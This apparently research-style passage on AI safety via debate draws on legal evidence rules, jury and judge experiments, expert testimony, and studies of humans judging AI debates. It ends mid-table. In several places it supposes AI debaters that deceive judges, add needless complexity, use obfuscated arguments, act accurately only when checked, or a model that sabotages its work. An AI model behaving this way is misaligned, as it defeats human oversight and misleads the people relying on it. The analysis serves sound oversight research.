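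Members of the public answered in line with their cultural values, while the judges and lawyers did not. The law students were only modestly less biased than the public. But when Kahan and colleagues asked about climate change and legalising marijuana, the judges divided along the same cultural lines as everyone else. Their training seemed to protect them from this bias only when they were reasoning about law.

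An invented statute has no known correct reading, so agreement among judges with different values shows that they avoided one bias but doesn't show that they were accurate. Still, the result is a reason not to expect experienced trial judges to be impartial about other subjects, such as the risks of a new technology. People trained in the subject of the debate would be a better choice. Developers may struggle to find such people, because some of the developers' questions belong to fields too new to have established habits of judgement.

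All these vignettes were short. In *Judges in the Lab*, Holger Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave 299 judges from seven countries up to 55 minutes to decide an international criminal appeal, with briefs, a trial judgment, a statute and a precedent to consult. They varied the precedent, which should matter to the decision, and whether the defendant was sympathetic, which should not. The precedent had a barely detectable effect, which they estimated to be smaller than the effect of the defendant's character. The more realistic task did not make the judges look more disciplined, and the result makes it harder to believe that legal training reliably protects judges from irrelevant influences, even within law.

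### Rules for keeping evidence out

Courts do not rely on the fact-finder's judgement alone. The US Federal Rules of Evidence treat evidence as relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Relevant evidence is admissible unless a rule or another law excludes it. Under Rule 403, the trial judge weighs each item's value as evidence against its dangers.

Rule 404 bars using evidence of a person's character to argue that he acted in keeping with it. Suppose a man on trial for burglary has two earlier convictions for it. They make his guilt somewhat more probable, but the prosecution cannot use them to argue that he is the sort of person who burgles houses and therefore burgled this one. The risk is that jurors might give the record too much weight, or convict him for what he did before. The prosecution may be able to use the record for another purpose, such as showing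 that he knew how to disable a particular alarm.

Rules 801 and 802 deal with hearsay, a statement made outside the trial that one side offers to prove that what the statement says is true. If a neighbour told a police officer that she saw the man climb through the window, the officer generally cannot repeat this to the jury to prove that he did. The neighbour has to testify so the defence can cross-examine her. The rule has many exceptions. Courts also apply a separate reliability test to expert testimony.

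These rules are mainly meant to make verdicts more accurate. Others give up some accuracy for another benefit. Privilege keeps clients' conversations with their lawyers out of court so that clients will be frank. Rule 408 excludes settlement offers mainly because people would hesitate to make offers that a court could later use against them. Even a plainly true confession can be inadmissible because the police ignored a request for a lawyer.

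Developers have no such clients or suspects to protect, so the natural rules to copy in AI debate are those meant to aid accuracy. The reasoning behind Rule 408 might still apply in training, because debaters will learn never to concede if judges count every concession against the debater who makes it.

### What judges can and cannot disregard

In a trial without a jury, the judge often has to look at evidence to decide whether to exclude it. If she excludes it, she must then decide the case as if she had never seen it. Courts presume that she can. Wistrich and colleagues tested this presumption with 265 judges and seven kinds of inadmissible information, including the settlement demand in the case of the lost arm. The table gives their results for the other six.

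| Information | Decision | Judges who never saw it | Judges who saw it and had to ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged recording in which the plaintiff admits he never made the deal he is suing over | Found for the plaintiff | 56% | 29% |
| Complainant's sexual history in a sexual assault case | Convicted | 49% | 20% |
| Injured plaintiff's old fraud conviction | Average damages | $778,000 | $685,000 |
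| Facts a defendant revealed after prosecutors promised not to use them against him | Average sentence | 78 months | 86 months |
| Drugs and a gun from the car search | Found probable cause | 24% | 28% |
| Confession after police refused to call a lawyer | Convicted | 18% | 21% |

The differences for the car search and the confession could easily be due to chance, and the difference for the fraud conviction is only marginally significant. The judges usually ruled on the evidence themselves, and their rulings seemed to make little difference to how much it influenced them. Of the 36 judges who heard the recording, 12 ruled it admissible, and 25% of those found for the plaintiff, close to the 29% among judges who excluded it, although the groups are small.

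The judges who let the recording influence them failed by the law's standard, but their decisions probably became more accurate, because the recording was the best evidence in the case. The fraud conviction is the only item in the table that a rule excludes mainly because it might mislead, and its effect was weak. Sexual history is harder to classify. The rules against it protect complainants from humiliation, but it may also sway people more through stereotypes than through any value as proof.

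The experiments are therefore strong evidence that judges struggle to put aside useful information, and weaker evidence that they struggle to put aside misleading information. The clearest example of misleading information is the settlement demand, because the same injury was paired with demands of both $175,000 and $10 million. Even so, the judges may have learned something from the demand about how badly the teacher had suffered.

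Wistrich and colleagues could not explain why the judges managed to ignore the confession, which contained details that only the robber could have known. They suggest that the judges may have compensated by demanding more proof from the remaining evidence. They also point out that appeal courts would probably examine a conviction or a finding of probable cause more closely than the decisions in the other vignettes.

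Jurors also have trouble disregarding inadmissible evidence. Nancy Steblay and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of such evidence, with 8,474 participants. In a passage quoted in *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025), they report that it still had a small but robust effect on verdicts after a judge told jurors to disregard it. When the evidence favoured the prosecution, the instruction worked less well if the judge gave no reason or said only that the evidence was obtained illegally. *Brain Lessons* attributes the failures partly to many instructions being hard to understand and partly to people's dislike of being told what to do.

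More thoughtful fact-finders do not necessarily do better. In one experiment that Wistrich and colleagues cite, mock jurors who enjoyed effortful thinking were more likely to overcorrect for forbidden evidence, leaning too far against the side it favoured.

According to their review of earlier research, people are most likely to ignore information successfully when they have a reason to doubt the information itself. For example, damaging material about a defendant lost some or all of its influence on mock jurors who suspected the motives behind its disclosure. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* describes an experiment on four ways to help jurors disregard such evidence, including arousing suspicion and giving a substantive reason to disregard it.

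An opposing debater is well placed to supply both. Showing the judge why an argument misleads is likely to work better than instructing the judge to forget it. When no explanation will help, as may be true of an anchor, the only safe course is to keep the material from the judge. For courts, Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge rule on the evidence and a jury or a second judge decide the facts.

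### Screening the arguments in an AI debate

O'Keefe's proposal would divide the work in the same way. A mediator would read the debaters' arguments first and remove any that broke the rules, so the debate judge would never see them. Alternatively, developers could train debaters not to make such arguments. O'Keefe reasons that the rules of evidence developed over long experience with high-stakes arguments before human decision-makers, so the kinds of argument they exclude are worth watching for in AI debate.

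One objection is that the rules may have evolved to serve the legal system's purposes in general, of which finding the truth is only one. The people who changed the rules could also have been wrong about what misleads a jury. O'Keefe replied that finding the truth is the stated goal of evidence law, and that the low bar for relevance and most of the exceptions fit this goal. Courts mostly pursue their other aims by other means. For instance, time limits on lawsuits provide finality, and the criminal standard of proof protects the innocent. O'Keefe accepted that privilege is an exception, but noted that courts interpret it narrowly for this reason.

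The reply answers the worry about purpose well, but it doesn't address the worry about mistakes. Long experience improves a rule only if somebody can see when it fails, and courts rarely learn who was really guilty. They have therefore had little chance to find out whether a given rule makes verdicts more accurate. Appeals do not help much. Wistrich and colleagues cite a count for 1990, when the federal trial courts held about 20,000 trials and appeal courts reversed only 30 verdicts for errors about evidence.

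A more basic objection to excluding evidence, which goes back to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, is that a person seeking the truth should consider all the relevant evidence and discount what is unreliable. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer replied in *In Defense of Rule-Based Evidence Law* (2008) that excluding a whole category can lead to more accurate conclusions, even if some items in it would have helped, because people also make mistakes when they assess each item separately.

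Suppose that 30 out of 100 arguments of some type would help the judge and 70 would mislead her, all by the same amount. A mediator who sorts them correctly 60% of the time lets through 18 helpful arguments and 28 misleading ones, which is worse than excluding all 100. To do better than excluding them all, the mediator has to be right more than 70% of the time. If 70 were helpful and 30 misleading, a mediator who was right less than 70% of the time would be worse than admitting all 100.

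The calculation depends on knowing the proportions, which developers can learn more easily than courts can. Developers can hold debates on questions with known answers, remove one type of argument from half of the debates, and see whether judges are right more often with or without it. Such a test would be better evidence for a rule than the rule's history in the courts. But it would not cover types of argument that appear only when far more capable debaters argue about questions nobody can check.

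In a debate about whether a new AI model is safe to leave running unsupervised, Bob might argue that it is not, because a complicated statistical pattern in its internal activity shows that it is likely to sabotage its work. Alice might object that the pattern appears in every model built by a certain older method, several of which happened to misbehave. Only Alice and Bob understand the pattern well enough to tell whether she is right. If she is, Bob's argument is like the burglar's record, because he is condemning this model for the kind of model it is. But if she is wrong, the pattern may be the most important evidence in the debate.

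A human mediator faces the same capability gap as the debate judge and could do little better than guess. A mediator as capable as the debaters would have to be another AI system. If the developers could trust that system to rule honestly on Bob's argument, they could probably ask it whether the model is safe. Training the debaters not to make such arguments doesn't avoid the problem, because someone has to recognise the forbidden arguments to penalise them.

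The best remaining option is for Alice and Bob to argue about the objection in front of a separate person, while the debate judge sees only the result. This second debate could be as hard as the first, but it might lead to something a person can check. For example, the developers could look for the pattern in models that came from the older method and behaved well. If all of those models show it too, Alice's objection is strong. She has an incentive to object to every good argument Bob makes, so the developers would also need a way to discourage baseless objections.

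Screening is much easier when a rule concerns the form of an argument. A program can enforce a length limit or check a quotation against its source without understanding the subject. It could also rewrite both sides' arguments in the same plain style, which might reduce the effect of style that Liu and colleagues measured. But if the program misunderstood an argument, rewriting it could change its meaning. Rules like 403 and 404 are harder to apply, because somebody has to know what an argument proves before deciding whether it proves enough. O'Keefe's mediator would therefore be most useful where the debate judge already understands the arguments fairly well.

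### Verdicts on filtered evidence

Jurors in real trials reach a verdict after the judge has excluded some of the evidence, so studies of those verdicts measure the jurors and the exclusion rules together. If rules like Rule 404 work as intended, jurors never hear some of the arguments most likely to mislead them, and equally able people would do worse in an AI debate with no filter. Privilege has the opposite effect. A jury that never hears the plaintiff admit that he has no claim may decide wrongly through no fault of its own, and the same people might do better in a debate where nothing is secret. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

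Filtering also complicates comparisons between trial judges and juries. When a researcher asks a trial judge how she would have decided a case that a jury heard, she may know about a confession or a criminal record that she kept from the jurors. If she would have convicted and the jury acquitted, the difference might be due to her training or to the evidence she excluded. A fair comparison requires giving judges and jurors the same evidence, which vignette experiments can do.

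Trial judges sitting without a jury are closer to debate judges than jurors are, because they see the evidence they exclude and tend to apply the rules more loosely. Experiments that show mock jurors inadmissible evidence are also informative, because they measure what happens when the rules fail to keep evidence out. Findings from both deserve more weight than the performance of real juries when predicting how people will judge an AI debate in which no evidence is excluded.

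## Experiments and surveys on how courts handle expert witnesses

Trial judges screen evidence and jurors weigh it, and both need to understand what it proves. When they lack the knowledge to do so, the parties call expert witnesses, but the same lack of knowledge makes it hard to decide which expert to believe.

Learned Hand, later a famous federal judge, described this problem in 1901. *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* quotes him asking how jurors can choose between two statements based on experience foreign to their own, when the court needs an expert only because the jurors are "incompetent for such a task". Hand noted that courts had once handled technical disputes by picking jurors who knew the trade or by consulting skilled people the court chose itself. He wanted neutral experts to advise the jury.

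Judges have the same difficulty. In 1995 a federal appeals court had to decide whether to allow expert testimony that Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, had caused birth defects. The judges admitted in their opinion that they were largely untrained in science and no match for the witnesses, but still had to resolve disputes between respected scientists. Lawyers often say that the fact-finder should decide which expert is more credible. Saks (2023) calls this more of an illusion than a solution, because laypeople cannot tell how much of what they hear is accurate.

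The legal philosopher Scott Brewer made the most thorough version of the argument in "Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process" (1998). He considered four ways a non-expert might choose between two experts. She could try to assess the science herself, but she lacks the knowledge. She could look for contradictions, but a competent expert can be wrong without contradicting himself. She could judge the experts by their manner, but confidence is a poor guide to the truth. She could compare their credentials, but both may be well qualified, and knowing which credentials matter takes some knowledge of the field. Brewer concluded that a verdict reached in these ways is often arbitrary even when it is right. He thought that whoever has the legal authority to decide should also have the scientific competence.

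Developers can follow Brewer's advice only while some person is competent in the subject. Once nobody is, they need an answer like the one Ronald Allen and Joseph Miller gave in "The Common Law Theory of Experts: Deference or Education?" (1993). Allen and Miller argued that courts should prefer experts who teach the jury enough to reach its own conclusion over experts who ask the jury to defer to theirs. Allen's *The Conceptual Challenge of Expert Evidence* (2013) describes most trials as educational events, in which the fact-finder is expected to understand the evidence and reason from it to a conclusion.

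Suppose an accountant testifies that a company was insolvent in March. Jurors who simply accept this are deferring. If the accountant shows them that the company had debts of £12 million and assets worth £9 million, they can draw the conclusion themselves. They only have to learn the part of accountancy that the parties dispute. If the other side's accountant values a warehouse differently, the jurors can concentrate on that valuation. The hope behind AI debate is likewise that two experts can reduce a large disagreement to a small one that a layperson can settle.

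The weakness of this reply is that the experts who teach the jurors are partisans. A juror who knows no accountancy may find a bad explanation as convincing as a good one. Psychologists have used mock jurors to test whether people can learn from two opposing experts.

### Credentials and complexity

In *Complex Scientific Testimony*, Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996) showed mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, could have caused a plaintiff's illness. The researchers created four versions of the trial by making one expert's testimony more or less complex and that expert's credentials stronger or weaker. They predicted that jurors who could not follow the testimony would rely on other cues, such as the expert's credentials.

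*Complex scientific testimony* reports results that fit the prediction. Jurors found the expert with stronger credentials more persuasive, but only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, they relied mainly on what the expert said. The second result is good news for Allen and Miller, since it means laypeople use the content when they can follow it. However, Cooper and colleagues had only 54 participants, or 13 to 14 for each version of the trial, so the experiment is reasonable evidence for the direction of the effect but poor evidence for its size.

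It also doesn't show that the jurors were wrong to rely on credentials. Suppose that when two experts disagree, the better-qualified one is right 70% of the time, and a juror who tries to follow a complex argument picks the right side 55% of the time. Then she would do better to go by the credentials.

But jurors also fall back on cues that have no bearing on whether an expert is right. The Jury Expert, a magazine about trial research, describes an experiment by Regina Schuller and colleagues (2005) in which mock jurors set damages against a company whose guilt in a price-fixing case was already established. When the testimony was complex, the jurors awarded the plaintiff more if the expert was a man rather than a woman.

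Two debaters that are copies of one model have the same credentials, so a debate judge who cannot follow the argument cannot fall back on comparing credentials, which is sometimes useful. She can still use other cues, such as how confident or fluent each debater sounds, but a debater who is wrong can imitate these as easily as one who is right.

A debater can also choose how complex to make its arguments. If complexity makes the judge rely on style, a debater with a bad case and a good style gains by making the dispute harder to follow, and training will reinforce this habit even if nobody intends it. An honest debater would want to simplify the dispute, but cannot do so alone if the opponent keeps adding technical objections. A developer could tell judges to hold an unexplained technical point against whoever raised it. This would discourage needless complexity, but it would also penalise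 honest debaters whose best evidence is hard to explain.

### Learning from an opposing expert

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), an earlier stage of the Bendectin lawsuit, the US Supreme Court expected opposing experts to protect juries from bad science. Lora Levett's *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* reports three studies of why this safeguard was not working. The most direct test of the safeguard itself is an experiment that Levett and Margaret Kovera published in 2008.

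Mock jurors read a transcript of a criminal trial in which the defence called an expert. The expert's research was sound in some versions and had flawed methods in others. The prosecution called no expert, an expert who gave ordinary opposing testimony, or an expert who specifically addressed the methods of the defence expert's research. If opposing experts educate jurors, an expert who discusses the methods should lower jurors' opinion of flawed research and leave their opinion of sound research roughly unchanged.

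The invented figures below show the difference between education and general distrust. Each is the share of jurors who believe the defence expert.

| | Sound research | Flawed research |
|---|---|---|
| No opposing expert | 70% | 70% |
| Opposing expert educates jurors | 70% | 30% |
| Opposing expert makes jurors distrustful | 50% | 50% |

Levett and Kovera found that hearing an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of all the expert testimony but no better at noticing flaws (the pattern in the last row). Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, regardless of whether that expert discussed the methods of the defence's research or whether that research was sound.

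This is a serious warning for AI debate, because the jurors heard an informed opponent point out the actual flaw, which is what debate is supposed to provide. If a debate judge reacts by distrusting both sides, she is left with whatever she believed at the start. If the correct answer is counterintuitive and she gave it a 30% chance before the debate, the debater defending the wrong answer can win just by keeping her from learning anything.

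A debate judge may do better than these jurors, who read a fixed script and could not ask what a control group is for or make the defence expert answer the criticism. A debate judge can often do both, and the debaters can spend several rounds on the one flaw that matters. A trained debater would also learn which explanations work, so its objections could be clearer than the ones the experimenters wrote for the transcript. But a debater defending flawed research would likewise learn how to make a good objection seem minor.

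Laypeople also notice some flaws more easily than others. In mock-jury experiments by Bradley McAuliff and colleagues, people rated a study with no control group lower than a sound one. They did not give lower ratings to a study with a confound (a difference between the groups other than the one being tested) or to one whose experimenter knew which result was wanted. A missing control group is perhaps the easiest to notice because the juror only has to ask what the result is being compared with. The other two flaws require her to imagine another explanation for the result.

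In the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, Kovera summarises the research as showing that cross-examination and opposing experts only sometimes help jurors see flaws. Real juries may do somewhat better than these experiments suggest because they deliberate, and one juror who understands the problem can explain it to the rest. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans treats deliberation as a source of competence separate from individual jurors' abilities. Most proposals for AI debate use a single judge, so they lack this benefit unless the developer uses panels.

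### Judges as gatekeepers

In the United States, the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision made trial judges responsible for checking that scientific testimony is reliable before a jury hears it. *Expert Testimony*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the judge in this role as a gatekeeper. In 1997, the Court told appeals courts to defer to trial judges' decisions about expert testimony, and in 1999 it extended the reliability check to experts who are not scientists.

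According to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, the factors that *Daubert* told judges to consider include whether anyone has tested the theory or could test it, whether it has been peer reviewed, and how often the technique gives wrong results. Judges can also consider whether other scientists generally accept the theory. A theory that no possible observation could contradict is not falsifiable, and the Court took this as a sign that it isn't science. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, who disagreed with this part of the decision, wrote that he was at a loss to know what falsifiability meant here and suspected that some other judges would be too.

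Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains the test. The side offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the fact-finder, rests on enough facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and applies those methods reliably to the case. A 2023 amendment added that the judge must find each of these more likely than not. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, many courts had been treating these requirements as questions for the jury about how much weight to give the expert.

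The test works only if judges can recognise unreliable methods. Margaret Kovera and Bradley McAuliff (2000) examined this with 144 trial judges in Florida. Each judge read about a hostile-workplace lawsuit in which the plaintiff wanted a psychologist to testify about an experiment. Depending on the version, the experiment was sound, lacked a control group, had a confound, or involved a researcher who knew what result to expect. Some judges read that a peer-reviewed journal had published it, and others that it was unpublished.

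Neither the flaws nor the peer review detectably affected whether the judges would admit the testimony. But only about 17% of the judges would have admitted it, or about 25 people across all the versions. With so few, the study could easily have missed a modest ability to spot flaws, though probably not a strong one.

Sophia Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state trial judges about the *Daubert* factors. Most of the judges said the factors were useful. Only about one in 20 showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and about the same share did so for error rates. Most could explain peer review and general acceptance.

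A judge can use peer review and general acceptance without understanding the science, because both reflect what other experts think. To use falsifiability and error rates, she has to think about the method itself. The survey therefore suggests that judges were better prepared to defer to experts than to be educated by them. But the survey is 25 years old, and the judges answered without the briefs and hearings that would help them in a real case.

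Economists who work on competition cases are not confident in judges either. Baye and Wright cite an American Bar Association survey of 42 antitrust economists, of whom 24%, or about ten people, thought judges "usually" understand the economic issues in a case. They also quote Judge Richard Posner's view that the average judge or juror cannot understand every criticism of an econometric study, however well the econometrician explains it. Posner knew both law and economics unusually well, so his view deserves some weight. The survey is weaker evidence because it was small, economists whose side lost may blame the judge, and each respondent had to decide how much understanding was enough.

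The Florida experiment and the survey both tested what judges notice or know without help. In an AI debate, the opponent would point out the flaw. Lawyers often cannot do this in court. In research on attorneys, the flaws in a study did not affect whether they would ask the judge to exclude it. Expert witnesses mostly answer questions from lawyers, who may not understand the subject, while an AI debater is both advocate and expert. Debate should therefore bring more flaws to the judge's attention than a trial does. The judge must still recognize that the objection is right, and Levett and Kovera's result is more relevant to that than either study of judges.

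The bar association's task force and others have suggested reforms that would bring trials closer to AI debate. One is concurrent evidence, in which the two sides' experts testify together and can respond to each other directly. Other reforms, such as court-appointed experts, would bring back something like the neutral adviser Hand wanted. Developers would have little need for the debate if they had a neutral adviser as capable as the debaters.

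### Evidence from machines

Courts have begun to face the expert problem with AI systems in place of human experts. Rule 702 applies when an expert witness relies on an AI system, but doesn't clearly apply when no expert is involved. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. According to his abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

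The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close the gap. As first proposed, the rule would have required "machine-generated" evidence to meet the standards of Rule 702 whenever it would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought there was no problem yet to solve, but many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that such evidence was already appearing in court.

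In May 2026 the Committee revised its draft of Rule 707 but did not put it forward, because it wanted experts in the technology to look at it first. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for at least three years. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were moving towards shelving the judiciary's AI rules.

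The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced its output. Under the Committee's draft note, a court should usually exclude the evidence when nobody can explain this, but the side offering it may overcome the problem by showing how developers trained the system and giving proof, such as validation studies, that it makes few errors. The court should also ask whether those studies resemble the case at hand and whether the opponent and independent evaluators have had access to the system.

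A court that follows this advice can rely on a system with a good record even if it does not understand how the system works. This makes sense for a program that compares faces, which has no stake in the trial's outcome, but it is less safe for a debater trained to win. A debater might be accurate on test questions because it predicts that someone will check the answers, and less accurate on questions where it predicts that nobody will.

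The Committee's main worry about jurors and AI evidence is that nobody can cross-examine a machine process. It thinks the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply for the same reason, since cross-examination is the usual remedy for hearsay. Bellin disagrees and would extend the definition of hearsay to statements by AI systems, so that courts could use the existing exceptions to decide which statements to admit. An AI debater doesn't raise this difficulty in the same form, because the judge and the opponent can question it for as long as the protocol allows and can put the same question to several copies of it.

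Faked evidence could produce a general distrust like the one Levett and Kovera observed. Now that anyone can fake a convincing video, jurors might stop believing any video. The Committee's working draft of a rule on fakes does not directly address this danger, because it covers only challenges to particular items. To trigger an inquiry, a party would need evidence from which a reasonable person could conclude that a video was fake. The other side would then have to show that the video was more likely genuine than not. The Committee relies on existing rules, such as Rule 403, to handle attempts to make jurors doubt everything. It cites a case in which a court used that rule to exclude a demonstration of how easy it is to forge text messages, because the defence had not connected the demonstration to the messages in the case.

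A developer could adopt the same requirement for AI debate. Debaters could argue that a particular study lacks a control group, but they could argue that studies in the field are often wrong only if they connected this to the study in question. A person could often enforce the rule without deep knowledge of the subject, because she would only have to check whether the objection is about that study. The rule would not stop a debater from inventing a specific flaw. The opponent would have to answer that claim, and the judge would have to understand the answer.

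### What a superhuman debater keeps of the expert witness

Courts cope with human experts they cannot fully understand partly for reasons unrelated to the jury's skill. Another expert of similar ability can usually oppose each expert. Experts also have a record and reputation from outside the case, and they work at human speed, so others have time to check what they say.

A superhuman debater can face an equally able opponent by debating a copy of itself. But the two copies are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas human experts trained in different laboratories will often make different ones. If both copies believe the same false thing, neither will object to it. The debaters are also still more capable than the judge. When human experts disagree, a court can in principle ask a third expert who is as able as they are, but no person is as able as two superhuman debaters.

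AI systems can have much better documented track records than expert witnesses. No one has measured most witnesses' error rates, but a developer could test a model on 10,000 questions with known answers. How much the result helps a debate judge depends on the format. Suppose the model answers 95% of such questions correctly. If the model chooses its own answer and a critic attacks it, the judge can reasonably start out about 95% confident in the answer, then decide whether the critic has given her enough reason to change her mind. If the experimenter assigns the two answers to the debaters at random, the track record doesn't help her decide which debater is right, because both have the same record.

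The record also becomes less informative as questions get harder than those in the test. A human expert's reputation has the same limit in principle, but human experts rarely testify on matters that no one else in their field could assess. An expert who lies under oath also risks prosecution, and one whose colleagues catch a mistake may lose work for years. In training, the verdict alone determines an AI debater's reward, unless the developer later penalises it for claims that turned out to be false.

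Speed is easier to control than ability. A developer can cap the length of each statement and give the judge a week to consider it, which is more time than jurors usually get. But the cap doesn't limit how much thinking a debater does before making each statement. An expert witness may rehearse with a lawyer a few times, while a fast debater could try thousands of phrasings on a model of the judge and use the one most likely to persuade her. Under the 2018 proposal, developers would build such a model anyway to stand in for human judges during training, and they would have good reason to keep the debaters from consulting it.

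### Finding an answer and checking it

The capability gap can be small for checking an answer even when the gap for finding it is large. A mathematical result from 2026 shows how large this difference can be. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a rule stretches or shrinks space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another rule of the same kind can always undo the first.

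Mathematicians failed to settle the Jacobian conjecture for more than 80 years. By July 2026, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao's *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) notes that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

Two pieces of algebra are enough to verify a counterexample to this conjecture. The checker works out the determinant and sees that everything cancels except a constant. Then she finds two different starting lists that the rule turns into the same list. This proves that nothing can undo the rule, because there would be no way to tell which of the two lists to go back to. A mathematics student or ordinary software could do this without knowing how the model found the rule, whether the model is honest, or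 what its credentials are.

Hand's question is easy to answer in this sort of dispute. The jury can judge between the two experts because one of them can give it something to check. Some arguments are too long for any person to check, but a proof checker, a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language, can still check them. Someone then has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means, which is much less work than following the proof.

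Many of the questions developers most want to ask are harder to check. A debater might be able to show that an AI model will sabotage its work by producing one clear example. But to show that it never will, a debater would have to argue from many tests, from how the developers trained the model and from what its internal activity seems to mean. No short calculation would settle the matter. The gap in checking may then be almost as large as the gap in discovery, and a dishonest debater may be able to use an obfuscated argument. The judge would be like the jurors who heard complex testimony about PCBs, except that the debaters would not have different credentials to compare.

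A developer could measure the gap in checking for each type of question by having increasingly capable models debate questions with known answers and recording how often the same judges chose correctly. If the judges' accuracy held steady as the debaters improved, the gap in discovery would be doing little harm on that type of question. If their accuracy fell, the developer would know roughly how capable the debaters could become before the judges needed help.

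## Experiments in which people judge AI debates

Several research groups have measured how often people choose correctly when they judge debates on questions with known answers. Each group needed a capability gap between the debaters and the judge. Some created one by letting only the debaters read a document, which is easy to control. Others chose subjects that the debaters knew better than the judge did, which is closer to the problem developers will face. The highest accuracy figures all come from experiments with a hidden document.

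### Stories the judge has not read

Michael and colleagues used science-fiction stories of about 28,000 characters in their 2023 experiment. Each question had two answers. The researchers treated one as correct because all the readers with unlimited time had agreed on it, while most readers with only 45 seconds had answered wrongly. The 19 participants served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debating team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning.

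Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates between people and in 74% of 96 consultancies. If debate made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 4% of the time. Some questions were ambiguous, so the researchers estimated that the highest achievable accuracy was about 92.5%. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies, and debaters revealed an average of 3.5% of the story. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers introduced consultancy about four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed in that time.

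The researchers ran the same test with GPT-4, then one of the strongest models, in place of the human debaters. Judges were right in 78% of these debates and 80% of the consultancies, so adding an opponent had no detectable benefit. When GPT-4 defended the wrong answer as a consultant, judges still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 60% for human consultants. An opponent is most useful when an adviser can deceive the judge, which GPT-4 could not yet do well.

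Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a clear advantage for debate with AI debaters. They used stories from the same collection and a later model, GPT-4-Turbo, and a second model picked the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

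In both experiments, the judges saw marked quotations from the story, which the debaters could select but not invent. Milgrom and Roberts expected opposed advocates to inform even an unsophisticated decision maker under this condition. The results are therefore good evidence that an opponent brings out hidden facts, but weaker evidence that a person can follow an argument beyond her own ability. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. Michael and colleagues review two 2022 studies in which judges could skim the story for 90 seconds. Debates of one or two turns did not make those judges significantly more accurate.

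### Good judges and common mistakes

The judges in the 2023 experiment differed widely in accuracy. The best two got all 36 of their human debates right, and every judge in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. If the two halves judged the same number of debates, the bottom half as a group was right at most 78% of the time.

Some of this spread must be luck. Two judges chosen in advance, each with a true accuracy of 84%, would get 36 out of 36 between them about once in 500 attempts. But the researchers singled out these two after seeing the scores, and the top scorers in any group tend to look better than they are. Real differences in skill are still likely. Experience of arguing probably doesn't explain them, because 16 of the 19 participants had some.

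Michael and colleagues also labelled the causes of every wrong verdict in the human debates and consultancies, often more than one per verdict. The table lists the main causes.

| Cause of the mistake | Share of wrong debates | Share of wrong consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
| Dishonest side played to the judge's false intuition | 29% | 24% |
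| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Honest side did not answer its opponent | 21% | 0% |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| Judge relied on superficial behaviour | 13% | 8% |
| Rhetoric persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |
| Judge could not get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |

These percentages are based on 24 debates and 25 consultancies, so each case accounts for about four percentage points. Hidden evidence was the main problem in consultancies. Debates failed more often because the judge was inattentive or impatient, or because the honest debater argued badly. In a third of the debates that judges got wrong, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing her mind. A rule requiring one more round, which judges need no special skill to follow, might have prevented some of those errors.

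The table shows little effect from rhetoric, but it may understate that effect because the labels depend on what the researchers could see in a transcript. A judge swayed by a confident tone may not know it, and may give a respectable reason for her verdict.

Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21 after a test phase. They chose people who tended to agree with the others and who explained their verdicts well, so that the selection would not rely on the right answers. The 88% therefore describes a trained and selected group, and the experiment had no untrained or unselected group to compare it with. Developers could use the same selection method on questions that nobody can check, but it can favor people who share a mistake, because they also agree with each other.

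### Judges who already hold an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the stories and nearly always began close to even odds, but people who rate AI answers about medicine or politics often start with a firm view. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked them to judge claims such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had already checked the claims against journal articles. The debaters, two copies of GPT-4o, could read and cite relevant sources, so the capability gap between debaters and judges came partly from documents the judges couldn't see and partly from some real advantage in knowledge. Judges could question the debaters over three rounds.

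The table shows the percentage of correct judgements before and after each procedure, over 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
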